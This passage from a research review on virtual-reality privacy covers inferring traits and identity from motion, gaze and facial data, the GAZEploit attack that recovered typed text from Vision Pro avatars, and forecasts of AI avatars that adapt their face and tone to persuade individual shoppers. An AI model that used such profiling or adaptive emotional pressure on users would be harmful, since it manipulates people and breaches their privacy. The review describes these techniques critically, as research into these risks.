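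Other rooms tested mental abilities. Players had to press a button as soon as they saw a signal, which measured their reaction time. A wall showed the word "apple" in eight languages, and where players looked when reading it indicated which language they knew. Several puzzles, such as counting down from 100 by sevens, came from the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a screening test used in diagnosing dementia and other conditions.

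Tasks like these can reveal more than passive observation because a designer can prompt a revealing action from every player at a known time. In an ordinary game, people rarely stretch both arms out sideways, and they may play for years without meeting a puzzle that a colour-blind person would answer differently. Since everyone faces the same task, differences in their responses are more likely to come from the players themselves. Players also try hard because they want to win, and tests of memory or reaction time require that effort. Nair and colleagues conclude that the risk comes from the display as well as the sensors, because whoever controls the virtual world can influence what people reveal in it.

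The reasoning is convincing, but the experiment did not measure how much the design added, since nobody played an ordinary game for comparison. The experiment also relied on help that a real game would not have. Researchers listened for the passwords, pressed a key to move players between rooms and recorded some of the data by hand. They think a finished game could automate these tasks. The request to take off glasses or contact lenses for the eyesight puzzles would be harder to automate.

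The researchers told participants beforehand that the game would collect personal information and described the broad categories, but named the exact attributes only afterwards. When asked what the game had measured, no one correctly identified more than three attributes.

### Which results came from movement

The escape room used several sources of information, and some of its most striking results owe little to movement.

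| Attribute | Main source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Headset position | Within 5 cm for 76% of people |
| Wingspan | Controller positions in the arms-out pose | Within 7 cm for 78% |
| Low fitness | Depth of squats | 86% right |
| Reaction time above or below 250 milliseconds | Button press | 88% right |
| Red-green colour blindness | Password the player read | 100% right |
| Location | Network delay to several servers | Within 500 km for 94% |
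| Gender | Microphone, with body measurements | 98% right |
| Ethnicity | Microphone, with language and height | 98% right |

Voice alone predicted gender with 98% accuracy, so the body measurements can have added very little. It predicted ethnicity with 66% accuracy, and combining it with language and height produced the rest of the improvement. An operator without microphone access could not expect the same results. The headset and computer also supplied information directly, including the distance between the wearer's pupils, the headset model and the computer's processing power. The researchers suggest that expensive equipment and a large room could together indicate wealth, but they did not test this properly.

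Some of the high percentages are less impressive than they look. The software identified the dominant hand correctly for 96% of people, but 94% were right-handed, so always answering "right" would have done nearly as well. It also detected every reported disability, but the 50 participants reported only one physical disability and three mental ones, far too few to show that the method would work on other people.

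The result for age is harder to judge. The software used eyesight, reaction time, height, cognitive score and the time taken to finish the game to estimate everyone's age to within a year and a half. This is surprisingly precise, given that adults of the same age differ widely in all of these. The researchers trained and tested the software on different people, so it was not simply recognising them. But students were overrepresented, and an automated tool tried many combinations of inputs and learning methods on a small group, which makes it easier to find one that fits by chance. The *Beat Saber* software, with data from far more people, was right only 78.3% of the time when choosing between two age groups. Purpose-designed puzzles may explain part of the difference, but the result needs confirming in a larger and more varied group.

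### Twenty people in ten ordinary applications

More recent work has tested whether ordinary applications can reveal traits without specially designed puzzles. In *VR ProfiLens*, Jarin, Figueira and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people in 10 popular applications, including social, flying, shooting and rhythm games. Each person contributed five to six minutes per application and filled in a survey. The researchers also recorded hands, eyes and faces, but the results here use only the position and movement of the headset and controllers.

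The researchers cut the recordings into one-second blocks, summarised each block with five statistics and trained a model for each of 29 attributes. They repeatedly trained the models on some participants and tested them on the others, so no one was in both groups at once. The table gives the models' percentage scores for some of the attributes in four types of application.

| Attribute | Rhythm | Archery | Social | Flight |
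|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height, to within 5 cm | 100 | 90 | 80 | 44 |
| Gender | 94 | 92 | 85 | 65 |
| Physical fitness | 86 | 86 | 80 | 65 |
| Age | 68 | 70 | 68 | 70 |
| Stress | 81 | 87 | 88 | 90 |
| Fear of heights | 59 | 72 | 70 | 81 |
| Use of social media | 90 | 90 | 75 | 60 |

The activity affects what the software can infer. People sit down to fly a virtual aircraft, which hides their standing height, and the scores for height and gender drop. The score for fear of heights is better in flight than in the rhythm game, perhaps because flying triggers the fear. If so, an ordinary game can unintentionally prompt revealing reactions, as the escape room was designed to do. But the score for fear of heights was also 81% in applications that mostly involve handling objects, which have no obvious connection with heights.

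For traits such as gender and fitness, the most useful feature was often the headset's greatest height while the user was standing. Inferences about stress and anxiety depended more on how people turned and moved their heads and hands. This study measured stress through a survey answer, which is different from detecting a passing state of mind. Wen and Miller (2025) examined passing states in *Understanding Cognitive States from Head & Hand Motion Data* and found that software could detect confusion, hesitation and readiness about as well as human observers.

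The scores in *VR ProfiLens* can't be compared directly with the 2023 accuracies because most of them are F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with recall (the share of people with the trait whom the software finds), using the formula 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It has no fixed chance level of 50%. Suppose 16 of 20 people describe themselves as organised, and the software answers "organised" every time. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 100%, so its F1 score for that answer is 89%, even though the answer doesn't depend on how anyone moves. High F1 scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common each answer was.

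The small number of participants is a bigger problem. Jarin and colleagues scored each one-second block separately, so their thousands of test cases come from only 20 people. If the software consistently gets one person wrong, about 5% of the test cases will be wrong. The 29 attributes and seven types of application also produce 203 scores from body movement alone, so some are likely to be high by chance.

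The figures for social media use show how this could mislead. The score for inferring how much someone uses social media was 90% in a rhythm game, though it is hard to see why the game would reveal this. Across the seven types of application, the scores for social media use and gender had a correlation of 0.96. A plausible explanation is that the software was detecting gender, or the difference in height that goes with it, and that women and men in this small group used social media differently, which might not be true of another 20 people.

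The study therefore supports the 2023 finding most strongly for body size and closely related traits. Its evidence about personality, habits and mental health is less reliable. The study had no participants under 18, and the escape room's players were all adults, so neither experiment shows whether software could tell a child from an adult by movement.

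## What the eyes, the face and physiological signals reveal

Head and hand movements reveal body size fairly well but reveal less about what someone is thinking or feeling. Eye and face trackers seem better suited to that, because they record where people look and how their faces react, but researchers have done little to test this. Of the 62 attack papers that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, 49 studied recognition and only seven studied mental or emotional states. The best evidence on eyes and faces is therefore also about identity.

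### What the trackers measure

An eye tracker uses small cameras or other sensors near the headset's lenses to estimate the direction of each eye. When someone looks along a virtual shelf, their eyes rest on one product for a moment (a fixation), then jump to the next (a saccade). If a product rolls off the shelf, their eyes follow it smoothly. Many trackers also record pupil size and when the eyes blink.

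A face tracker turns camera images into a list of numbers called blendshape weights. Each weight gives the strength of one preset movement, such as dropping the jaw or raising the left cheek, usually from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full movement). A smile might appear as 0.7 for each corner of the mouth and 0.4 for each cheek, with no record of why the person smiled. An avatar with the same preset movements can then smile by the same amount. In VRChat's test version, avatar creators can set up these expressions in the avatar's settings, according to Luna.

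### Recognising people by their eyes

Some headsets, including Apple's Vision Pro, can recognise their owner by the pattern of the iris. According to the survey *Eye-tracked Virtual Reality* (2023), eye movements are less accurate for logging in. They matter more for privacy, however, because an application may receive gaze directions without receiving a picture of the eye.

The largest experiment used recordings of 9,202 people wearing a headset with eye tracking about as good as the Meta Quest Pro's. Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev (2024), in *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR*, trained software on 6,747 of them and tested it on the other 2,455. Participants followed a jumping dot with their eyes, and the software compared 20 seconds of this with an earlier recording. At a threshold strict enough that it would accept only one impostor in 50,000, the best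 version rejected the right person 2.4% of the time.

The result depended heavily on which data the software received. The optical axis runs through the centres of the eyeball and pupil. The visual axis runs from the most sensitive part of the retina to whatever the person is looking at. The angle between the two differs from person to person, and the headset estimates it during a short calibration.

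| Data the software received | Equal error rate | Right person rejected at the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Visual axis of one eye | 8.53% | 99.2% |
| Visual axis of both eyes | 3.73% | 93.1% |
| Both axes of both eyes | 0.08% | 17.7% |
| Both axes of both eyes, with longer training and four models combined | 0.04% | 2.4% |

When the software received only the difference between the two axes, its equal error rate was 0.27%, far lower than with the visual axis of both eyes. Much of the identifying information therefore seems to come from the anatomy of the eye and not from how people move their eyes. An application that receives only gaze direction would be at a considerable disadvantage in identifying people, although Lohr and colleagues did not report whether longer training would help.

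The two recordings of each person were also close together in time, and the researchers expect accuracy to fall over longer intervals. If both recordings used the same calibration, the software may have partly recognised that calibration, which could differ on another day.

Lohr and colleagues conclude that gaze alone cannot identify people in a very large group, estimating that accuracy would fall to the level of guessing at about 148,000 people. This offers limited reassurance because they based the estimate on a weaker version of the software, which rejected the right person about 70% of the time at the strict threshold, and extended a curve far beyond the 5,202 people available for testing. The curve eventually drops below zero, which is impossible for accuracy. At the best version's threshold, comparing a stranger with 55,541 stored profiles would produce only about one false match,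 compared with about 770 for the best ball-throwing system described earlier.

### Effort, interest and health

Eye data may also reveal a person's fatigue, mental workload, emotional state and personality. *Exploiting the Uncoordinated Privacy Protections of Eye Tracking and VR Motion Data* (Aziz and Komogortsev, 2024) lists earlier studies that inferred these from it.

Mental effort widens the pupils. In *Pupil Diameter and Load on Memory* (1966), Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty found that people's pupils widened as they took in a string of digits to remember, and narrowed again as they repeated it. Pupils also respond to light, but a VR platform controls the brightness of the picture and could correct for this. It would still have trouble telling effort from excitement, since excitement also widens the pupils.

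Gaze can also reveal a preference before someone states it. In *Gaze Bias Both Reflects and Influences Preference* (2003), Shinsuke Shimojo and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. In the moments before they answered, people looked increasingly at the face they were about to choose. The operator of a virtual shop could look for the same pattern when a customer compares two jackets. But evidence from virtual shops is scarce. The experiment required a choice between two faces, whereas a shopper may stare at a jacket because it is ugly or because the price is hard to read.

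Doctors examine eye movements for signs of neurological disease, so a headset could record some of the same signs, though a game could not necessarily use them to diagnose its players. Even a real difference between patients and healthy people as groups can be too small to classify an individual. False positives are also a serious problem for rare diseases, as they were for the disability predictions from *Beat Saber*.

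### Typed text exposed by an avatar's eyes

Gaze reveals much more when people use it to control something. On the Vision Pro, a wearer can type on a virtual keyboard by looking at a key and confirming with a finger gesture. Apple does not give applications the raw gaze data, but during a video call the headset can show other people a Persona, a lifelike image of the wearer that copies their eye movements.

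Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) found in *GAZEploit* that software could use a video of someone's Persona to work out what they were typing. They tested 30 people in recorded Zoom meetings. The right key was among the software's five best guesses 92.1% of the time for messages, 86.1% for email and web addresses, 77% for passwords and 73% for numerical passcodes.

These figures are for single keystrokes, and recovering a whole password is harder. If errors were independent, the five guesses would include the right character at every position of an eight-character password only about 12% of the time, and an attacker would still have to find the right combination. Private messages are more exposed, because a reader can often understand a sentence with a few wrong letters.

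The researchers told Apple about the flaw in April 2024, and Apple fixed it that July in version 1.3 of the headset's operating system. MacRumors' *Apple Fixes Vision Pro Security Flaw That Could Expose What You Typed* (2024) reports that the Persona now stops while the virtual keyboard is in use, and that nobody was known to have used the attack outside research. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-40865* (2024), an entry in a Spanish government list of security flaws, rates the flaw as medium severity, 5.3 out of 10.

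At the time, few people were at risk because only the Vision Pro combined eye tracking, typing by gaze and an avatar that showed the wearer's eye movements. The flaw still matters for other devices. Apple had withheld gaze data from applications but displayed the same eye movements on the avatar's face, where anyone on the call could record them. The fix also covers only the avatar. *GAZEleak* (2026) describes how to infer passcodes by watching the wearer from outside, because people tend to move their heads with their eyes.

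### Protecting one signal leaves the others open

Faces may identify people even better than eyes do. Jarin, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *BehaVR*, asked 20 people to use 20 ordinary applications with a Quest Pro, which took each person five to six hours. Everyone used each application twice, typically for three to four minutes. The researchers trained a separate model to identify people from each kind of signal, using the first session for training and the second for testing. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time.

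The 64 facial readings identified 90% to 100% of the people, depending on the application. Head and controller movements identified 70% to 100%, eye data 70% to 95% and hand tracking 35% to 90%. In most applications, five seconds of facial data were enough for an accuracy of at least 85%. When an application was missing from the training data, accuracy with facial data was 70% to 100% if it was similar to those used in training, and mostly 20% to 65% if it was not.

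These rankings are rough because the experiment had only 20 participants. It also doesn't show whether software would recognise a person's facial movements weeks later. It is still valuable because few attack papers use face data.

Jarin and colleagues tested two pairs of signals in applications where single signals had done relatively poorly, but never combined all four signals in one model. Adding eye data to body movement raised accuracy by up to ten percentage points, and combining eye data with hand tracking raised it by five to ten.

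An attacker with access to several signals also has alternatives when one is missing. On Meta's platform, an application must ask permission to use eye, face or hand-tracking data, while body movement is more widely available without a permission check. An attacker may therefore still be able to use body movement when a user refuses eye tracking, even though that user might reasonably expect to be harder to identify.

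Aziz and Komogortsev tested this with recordings of 38 people who had explored virtual scenes in two sessions. To hide identity, they altered the gaze data with one existing method and the head and hand data with another. They then trained new software on each combination of altered and unaltered data.

| Data the software received | Identification accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gaze, unprotected | 62.5% |
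| Gaze, protected | 10% |
| Head position, unprotected | 60% |
| Protected gaze and unprotected head position | 70% |
| Unprotected gaze, protected head and hands | 48.9% |
| All three, unprotected | 75% |
| All three, protected | 40.8% |

The researchers give the chance level as 2.6%, or one in 38, but they tested each model only on the quarter of participants left out of its training, which is nine or ten people. If the software chose only among those people, guessing would be right about 10% of the time, which would mean the protected gaze data revealed almost nothing about identity. Adding the unprotected head data brought accuracy back to 70%. The head data were enough to identify people, as they had been without any gaze data, and did not undo the protection of the gaze data.

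The difference between 62.5% and 70% means little, because accuracy varied widely between the small test groups. The 48.9% probably underestimates the risk. Aziz and Komogortsev think the software made little use of the gaze data because it also received many more channels of protected head and hand data. An attacker who noticed this could discard the protected channels and use gaze alone, which was right 62.5% of the time.

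### Expressions and feelings

Recognising someone by their facial movements does not require knowing what the movements mean, but reading their emotions does. Cameras can measure quite accurately that someone has raised their cheeks and the corners of their mouth, but psychologists have argued for decades about whether emotions can be inferred from such movements.

The American psychologist Paul Ekman argued that a few basic emotions, such as anger and happiness, each have a characteristic facial expression that people everywhere share. More recent evidence gives this view some support. In *Sixteen Facial Expressions Occur in Similar Contexts Worldwide* (2021), Alan Cowen and colleagues used software to classify expressions in six million videos from 144 countries, and found that particular expressions tended to appear in similar situations across the world.

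*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, came to a more sceptical conclusion. It found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But many angry people don't scowl, and people also scowl when concentrating or confused. How people express a feeling varies with their culture, the situation and the individual.

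These findings are compatible. An expression can be linked to an emotion on average, across millions of videos, and still be a poor guide to how one person feels at one moment. Suppose someone is happy half the time, and smiles in 60% of happy moments and 30% of other moments. Software that treated every smile as a sign of happiness would be wrong for one smile in three, and would miss 40% of the happy moments. A better camera would not help, because the example already assumes that the software detects every smile correctly.

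The experiment by Jarin and colleagues shows how easily the two steps can merge. The researchers grouped facial readings by emotion, with raised cheeks and mouth corners standing for happiness. In social applications, the happiness and surprise groups each identified at least 95% of the players. The happiness group identified fewer in a shooting game (80%) and a flight simulator (75%), where the fear group identified at least 90%. The researchers took this as a sign that the applications had provoked those emotions. But the percentages measure how well the movements identified people, and a player may tense their face while aiming without being afraid. In *Job Simulator*, one of the most useful readings was a jaw movement, which the researchers link to players eating a virtual doughnut.

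### Heart and brain signals

People can't fake a heartbeat as they can a smile, but measuring the heart or brain may still give only a rough idea of what they feel. In *Affective Computing in Virtual Reality* (2018), Javier Marín-Morales and colleagues recorded the heart and brain activity of 60 people in four virtual rooms, each designed to be either calming or exciting and either pleasant or unpleasant. Software correctly identified whether a person felt calm or excited 75% of the time and whether the feeling was pleasant 71% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. This is still a long way from telling anger from fear, and it required sensors that ordinary headsets lack.

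*When VR Meets BCI* (2026) reports detecting blinks with 100% accuracy using the motion sensor of a Meta Quest 2, which has no eye tracker. Blinks also leave a trace in recordings of electrical activity from the scalp. This trace differs between people, so the paper suggests that it could help identify them.

### Software that responds to a supposed emotion

*Rekindle*, a VR story made at Northeastern University in Boston, uses the player's facial expressions as input. In one scene, a stranger in a dance club pays the player a compliment. The software compares the player's facial movements with 70 that occur in typical expressions. If the corners of the mouth lift and the eyes narrow, it treats the player as happy, according to Northeastern University. *Fostering Emotional Perspective-Taking* (Fan, Harteveld and Sivak, 2026) presents the game as research into how stories can use players'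 emotions to help them see another person's point of view. Because it is a university project, it does not show that companies already sell games that work this way. *This VR empathy game could be the start of something much creepier* (Vargas, 2026) suggests that similar technology could spread to therapy and safety systems.

In a game, misreading a player's emotion does little harm. A player who smiles at the stranger out of politeness may get a scene they did not want. Players may also learn to smile on purpose to control the game. The same mistake would matter more in therapy, where a program might take a patient's polite smile for progress and move on too soon.

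Software can use a facial expression to influence someone without identifying the emotion behind it. If customers who raise one eyebrow tend to buy after a discount, a shop's software can learn, from only a record of faces and purchases, to offer the discount whenever a customer raises an eyebrow. Sceptics of emotion reading have good reason to doubt a company that says its software can detect what users feel, but even if they are right, software could still use people's expressions to influence them.

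A platform could also learn the habits of one person. Much of the sceptics' case depends on differences between people and situations, which matter less when the platform has recorded the same customer in the same shop many times. It might learn that this customer frowns before agreeing to things, even though most people who frown are about to refuse.

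## How an avatar can be adapted to influence one person

A virtual shop can use a feedback loop to learn to offer a discount whenever a customer raises an eyebrow. The headset senses what the customer does, and software uses this to estimate things such as the customer's age or the chance that they are about to leave. The software then chooses how the AI avatar behind the counter will look, sound, move or speak. It records the customer's response and updates its predictions so that its next choice can be slightly better.

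Software can adjust more features of an avatar than of an ordinary advert. It can deliver the same sentence with an older or younger face, in a warmer voice, from closer by or after a longer pause, and it can change any of these during a conversation.

### Choosing the version most likely to work

The choice can be written as a formula:

*a*ₜ = arg max E[*R* | *a*, *p*, *s*ₜ], taken over every *a* in *A*

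*A* is the set of available avatar versions, and *a* is one of them, such as a cheerful face with a low voice. The profile, *p*, is the operator's stored data about the customer, such as age, purchases and responses to earlier avatars. The signals at moment *t*, *s*ₜ, might include where the customer is looking and what they have just said. *R* is the response the operator wants, expressed as a number, such as 1 for a sale and 0 for no sale. The vertical bar means "given", and E is the expected value, the average response the software predicts for this version, profile and set of signals. "Arg max" means picking the version with the highest prediction, and *a*ₜ is the version picked.

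Suppose a customer has just put a jacket back on the rail. For someone with this profile and these movements, the software predicts that a cheerful assistant would sell the jacket 10% of the time, a neutral one 8% and a disappointed one 12%, so it makes the assistant look disappointed. If the customer then turns towards the door, the signals change, and another version of the assistant may have the highest predicted chance of a sale.

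At first, the predictions are little more than guesses. If the shop always used the version that currently looked best, it might never discover that it was wrong about the others, so it also has to try those some of the time. Computer scientists call this a contextual bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, and websites already use methods for solving it to choose headlines and adverts.

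The formula does not include the customer's reason for responding, so an assistant that mentions that the jacket is waterproof is scored in the same way as one that looks hurt. A virtual tutor could use the same loop and set *R* to 1 whenever a pupil solves the next problem. Whether the loop manipulates people therefore depends on which response the operator rewards and which versions of the avatar the operator allows the software to use.

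### Why the software needs other people's data

Suppose the predictions are correct, and the cheerful assistant really does sell the jacket 10% of the time and the disappointed one 12%. The shop needs a surprising amount of data to find this out. The usual formula for the number of encounters with each version is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two response rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. With rates of 10% and 12%, the test needs about 3,800 encounters per version, or 7,700 in total.

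A customer who visited once a day would take 21 years to supply that many, while a shop with 100,000 visitors a day would have them in under two hours. A platform therefore has to learn mostly from many users and apply the results to similar people, and it needs profiles to tell who is similar. If an avatar's disappointed face works best on older customers, the shop can use it on an older customer's first visit. Trait inference could estimate the age of someone who never gave it, and identification could link a new account to an old profile.

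Dividing people into groups increases the number of encounters needed. The shop would need about 77,000 to run the same test separately in ten groups, although some statistical methods reduce this number by sharing information between groups.

The software can learn large effects much faster than small ones. If a customer bought 10% of the time from a cheerful assistant and 30% of the time from a disappointed one, about 60 encounters with each would be enough to detect the difference. A customer who visited daily would supply those in four months, so a platform could discover a strong personal weakness. The platform could also measure something more frequent than sales, such as glances at the avatar, but an avatar that attracts more glances may not increase sales.

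The figure of 3,800 is a guide to the scale of the problem, not a minimum. A shop can act with less certainty than a scientist would need, because it loses little by favouring whichever face is performing slightly better and switching later.

Errors in the profile make personalisation less valuable. Suppose half of all customers buy 12% of the time when the assistant looks disappointed and 10% of the time when it looks cheerful, and the other half do the reverse. If every customer saw the same expression, 11% of encounters would end in a sale. Choosing the right expression for every customer would raise that to 12%. If software could tell the two groups apart with 63% accuracy, as it did when predicting mental disability in *Beat Saber* players, the rate would rise only to 11.26%. Those 2,600 extra sales per million encounters could matter on a huge platform, but the shop would need about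 230,000 encounters with personalisation and as many without it to confirm that it was helping.

### From a teacher's smile to an AI spokesperson

The idea of showing each person a different version of the same avatar is at least 20 years old. Bailenson's mid-2000s chapter *Transformed Social Interaction in Collaborative Virtual Environments* explains why VR makes this possible. Each person's device draws the other avatars from movement data, so software can alter that data differently before it reaches each recipient.

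Jeremy Bailenson, a communication researcher at Stanford University, calls this transformed social interaction. It can change what people can perceive, the setting they share, or how someone looks and behaves. For example, a display might show a teacher whether they are dividing their attention equally among the pupils. Every pupil in a class of twenty could sit directly in front of the board and see the others behind them. The teacher's avatar could also smile at pupils who learn better from a smiling teacher while looking serious to the rest.

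Some early experiments tested eye contact. In a real room, a speaker who looks at one listener 65% of the time has at most 35% left for anyone else. In VR, the speaker can appear to look straight at every listener all the time. In three projects that Bailenson summarises, a presenter read a passage to two listeners, with either normal gaze or constant eye contact with both. None of the listeners detected that the constant gaze was artificial, but under it they looked back at the presenter more often and found the passage more persuasive. The effect on persuasion was stronger for women. The projects are evidence that people can miss an alteration that influences them. Because the software treated both listeners alike, they did not test whether fitting an avatar to one person adds to the effect. Other experiments fitted the avatar to the listener by copying the listener's movements or blending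 the listener's face into the avatar's.

In Bailenson's classroom, a human teacher decides what to change and for whom. Louis Rosenberg, an American engineer who heads the company Unanimous AI, has argued since 2022 that software working for a sponsor could make that decision instead. In *The Metaverse* (2022), he warned that feedback control in virtual worlds could threaten people's freedom of thought. In *The Metaverse as an AI-mediated Tool of Targeted Persuasion* (2023), he compared the system to a thermostat, which checks a house's temperature against the setting its owner chose and turns the heater on or off to close the gap. In Rosenberg's version, the user replaces the house, the headset's sensors replace the thermometer, a sponsor's agenda replaces the chosen temperature, and AI avatars replace the heater.

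Rosenberg expects sponsors to use two main tools, virtual spokespeople and virtual product placements. A virtual spokesperson is an AI avatar that promotes something in conversation. Rosenberg (2023) forecasts that real-time adaptation will make these avatars highly persuasive. A virtual product placement is an object, person or event that a sponsor pays to insert into someone's surroundings. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) imagines a sports fan in augmented-reality glasses who passes a stranger wearing the shirt of the fan's favourite team. The shirt advertises a bar a few streets ahead, and other people on the pavement may see something else.

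In Rosenberg's main example, someone in a café overhears a couple praising their new car, without knowing that the conversation is an advert. The couple are AI avatars, and software has chosen their age, clothes and way of speaking to suit the listener. They talk more about performance if the listener's pupils widen when they mention the engine, and they stop talking about self-driving if the listener's blood pressure rises when they mention it.

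The 2026 chapter extends the idea to avatars that adapt their gender, hair colour, accent and mannerisms to each person, and to shops that subtly brighten the aisle that holds the more expensive goods. Rosenberg also points out that a customer may think they have met ten different assistants when one platform has operated all ten and learned from every conversation, an advantage no human salesperson has.

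All of these scenarios are arguments and forecasts. The thermostat comparison explains the loop well but makes it look easier to run than it would be. A thermometer measures temperature accurately and a heater reliably warms a house, but pupils are a much less reliable guide to interest, and nobody can be sure how a given remark will affect a given listener. In Rosenberg's own 2026 version of the café scenario, the listener's pupils contract at a provocative remark, although excitement normally widens them.

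One conversation is also too short to reveal a small difference between two sales tactics. The software behind the couple in the café could track the listener's attention from moment to moment, but it would need existing data from thousands of other people to predict which remarks tend to sell cars. The stored data is therefore at least as important as the live signals.

Rosenberg's most direct proposed remedy is a ban on real-time feedback loops in which AI agents try to become more persuasive. Platforms would also have to stop storing records of people's behaviour and limit their use of emotional data. Virtual spokespeople would have to look different from human representatives, announce when they are promoting something and name the sponsor. Product placements would need a visible mark, such as a glow. The ban would probably be the hardest to apply, since a virtual fitness trainer that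 adjusts its encouragement to keep someone exercising uses the same kind of loop.

### What companies offer in 2026

Many of the individual steps already exist in products, though mostly in separate ones.

| Step | In products | In experiments or forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Movement and speech; eyes and faces on some headsets | Experiments: heart and brain activity |
| Estimate | Interests, from conversations with an AI assistant | Experiments: age and other traits from movement. Forecast: reliable reading of feelings during a conversation |
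| Choose | Adverts for each user; a character's voice and personality, set by its creator | Experiment: eye contact with every listener at once. Forecast: a face and voice fitted to each customer |
| Observe | Clicks, speech and actions in a game | Experiment: facial expressions that steer a story |
| Update | Selection of adverts and posts | Forecast: sales tactics revised from bodily reactions |

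In 2023, Rosenberg cited the Quest Pro as proof that a headset on sale could track faces and eyes. Luna (2026) reports in *Meta Is Winding Down Quest 2 & Quest Pro Support Next Year* that Meta will release its last feature update for the Quest Pro by March 2027. Few newer headsets track the face.

AI characters that hold spoken conversations are already on the market. In September 2025, Meta let all creators on its social platform, Horizon Worlds, add them to the virtual worlds they build, according to UploadVR's *Horizon Worlds Creators Can Now Add Scriptable Conversational AI NPCs* (2025). Only adults in the United States could talk to them at launch. The first versions had no bodies, but Meta's *Meet the Newest GenAI Tools* announced embodied ones. The creators are ordinary users, who write a character's backstory and instructions and choose from dozens of synthetic voices. Meta warns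 users that these characters may look similar to others in a world, and that the system may process background sounds as well as speech.

World creators can also write scripts that send the character information about events, such as a player picking something up, and give it a motive for its next line. In UploadVR's example, a script signals that a laser has pierced a character's armour, and the character cries out that it is badly hurt. A creator could use the same method to make a shop assistant act hurt whenever a customer puts a jacket back. This would be a crude form of the loop because the same handwritten rule would apply to everyone. The system would need a profile of each customer and a record of past sales to learn which customers give in.

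In March 2026, Meta announced that it would remove Horizon Worlds from VR headsets, then partly reversed the decision and kept the older worlds, according to *Meta Removing Worlds From Horizon Mobile App, May Rebrand As Meta VR* (Luna, 2026). Worlds are now largely moving to a phone app called Horizon Create, and will also be available on Facebook and Instagram. It is unclear how many of the talking characters people can still meet in a headset.

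Roblox, a platform of user-made games that people mostly play without a headset, offers creators similar tools. They turn players' speech into text, write a character's reply with a large language model and read the reply aloud. Roblox's *[Beta] Introducing the Speech-to-Text API* describes combining the three to make characters that work entirely by voice. The speech-to-text tool left testing in May 2026. According to Roblox's *[Full Release] Speech-to-Text API* (2026), it usually finishes less than half a second after a player stops speaking, and it is open to verified users aged 13 and over. The free version allows roughly five requests a minute per player, so a long chat soon reaches the limit unless the creator pays for more.

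There is less evidence from other platforms. UploadVR reported in 2025 that Rec Room, another social platform, offered its AI companion to paying subscribers. *Generative AI in Virtual Reality Communities* (Zhang, Zha and colleagues, 2025) studied VRChat users' discussions of generative AI, but these concerned making content and who owns it. In the forum thread *VRChat in-game banner advertisement*, someone who appears to work for VRChat says a banner promotes a community and is not an advert.

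### Where the advertising happens

Personalised advertising is much more developed outside the headset. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the adverts and posts they see. Someone who chats about hiking might see adverts for hiking boots. Meta excludes conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and several other subjects from advertising. The change includes conversations on Quest headsets and smart glasses, according to UploadVR's *Meta AI Data Will Be Used For Targeted Advertising From December*. The adverts appear on services such as Facebook and Instagram. Facebook changed its privacy policy to match, as Naidu (2025) recorded in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.

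Meta's headset privacy notice (2025) adds that the company stores transcripts by default for up to a year to improve its products. So speech in a headset can already influence which advert a person sees later on a phone. This connects several steps of the loop, but the advert is an ordinary one, and the data come from the user's words, not their posture or face.

In Quest apps, Meta bars outside developers and their advertising partners from targeting adverts with any Meta user data except an advertising ID. A store rule updated in March 2026, *VRC.Quest.Ads.1*, also allows only certain types of app to show adverts. These rules do not restrict what Meta does with its own data.

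Roblox has something closer to Rosenberg's product placements. Brands pay game creators to feature them temporarily, and since 4 May 2026 creators have had to register and label these deals, according to Roblox's *New Advertising Policies & Standards*. Roblox also bars other companies from running their own software in games to target adverts or measure responses, which makes it harder for an outside advertiser to build the loop. In January 2026, Roblox announced a new homepage advert format and more automated buying of adverts (Roblox, 2026). It now shows adverts to children under 13 too, but selects these adverts mainly by game, with some general information such as country, gender and age range. It collects no behavioural data for this and does no one-to-one targeting, according to AdExchanger's *Roblox Opens Up Advertising To Kids Under 13*.

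A branded object in a game is still very different from a virtual stranger that software creates for one person. The features that Meta and Roblox describe also do not adapt a character's face or voice to a customer's bodily reactions.

### Would it be worth the trouble?

Companies seem unlikely to build the full loop for headsets soon, because few people own headsets and their makers have struggled commercially. Meta's headset and glasses division took in $402 million in the first quarter of 2026 and lost about $4 billion, according to Sina's *Meta Platforms元宇宙业务8年烧钱超800亿美元，为何仍在收缩硬件押注AI？* (2026). UploadVR reports that Meta's executives now want Horizon Worlds to be "almost exclusively mobile". A company that needs thousands of encounters to test each idea will get them faster on services with more users. Roblox had 144 million daily users at the end of 2025, and Meta's AI assistant had more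 than a billion monthly users.

Phones also provide clearer evidence of what people want. Telling an assistant about a planned hiking trip probably reveals more about a person's need for boots than their pupil responses would. The language models behind talking characters cost money for every reply, so in 2025 UploadVR expected the first such characters to depend on subscriptions or a large company's subsidy. That cost could also push a platform towards the loop, because a sponsor could pay for the conversation instead.

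A common argument is that immersion shortens the time between observing a person and responding to them. In a viewpoint article, *How do brands exploit behavioural data in virtual spaces*, Nyagadza, Bashar and colleagues (2026) argue that VR lets a brand react "within the same psychological moment". In their hypothetical example, if a shopper hesitates, the system could offer a discount or display a notice that only two items are left, before the shopper has thought the purchase through. Rosenberg similarly argues that regulators who treat virtual worlds as three-dimensional social media overlook the effect of real-time feedback.

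A video app on a phone registers within a second that someone has swiped past a clip and can choose the next one accordingly, so speed alone does not set VR apart. A stronger argument for VR being different is that a headset can detect a reaction before the person has done anything, and an avatar can respond as a salesperson would, without obviously interrupting the conversation. The commercial value of this depends on whether posture, gaze and facial expression predict a purchase better than words and taps do. If they add only a little, a platform would need a very large number of users to profit from them, and most potential users are currently on phones.

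## Experiments on avatars that look or move like the user

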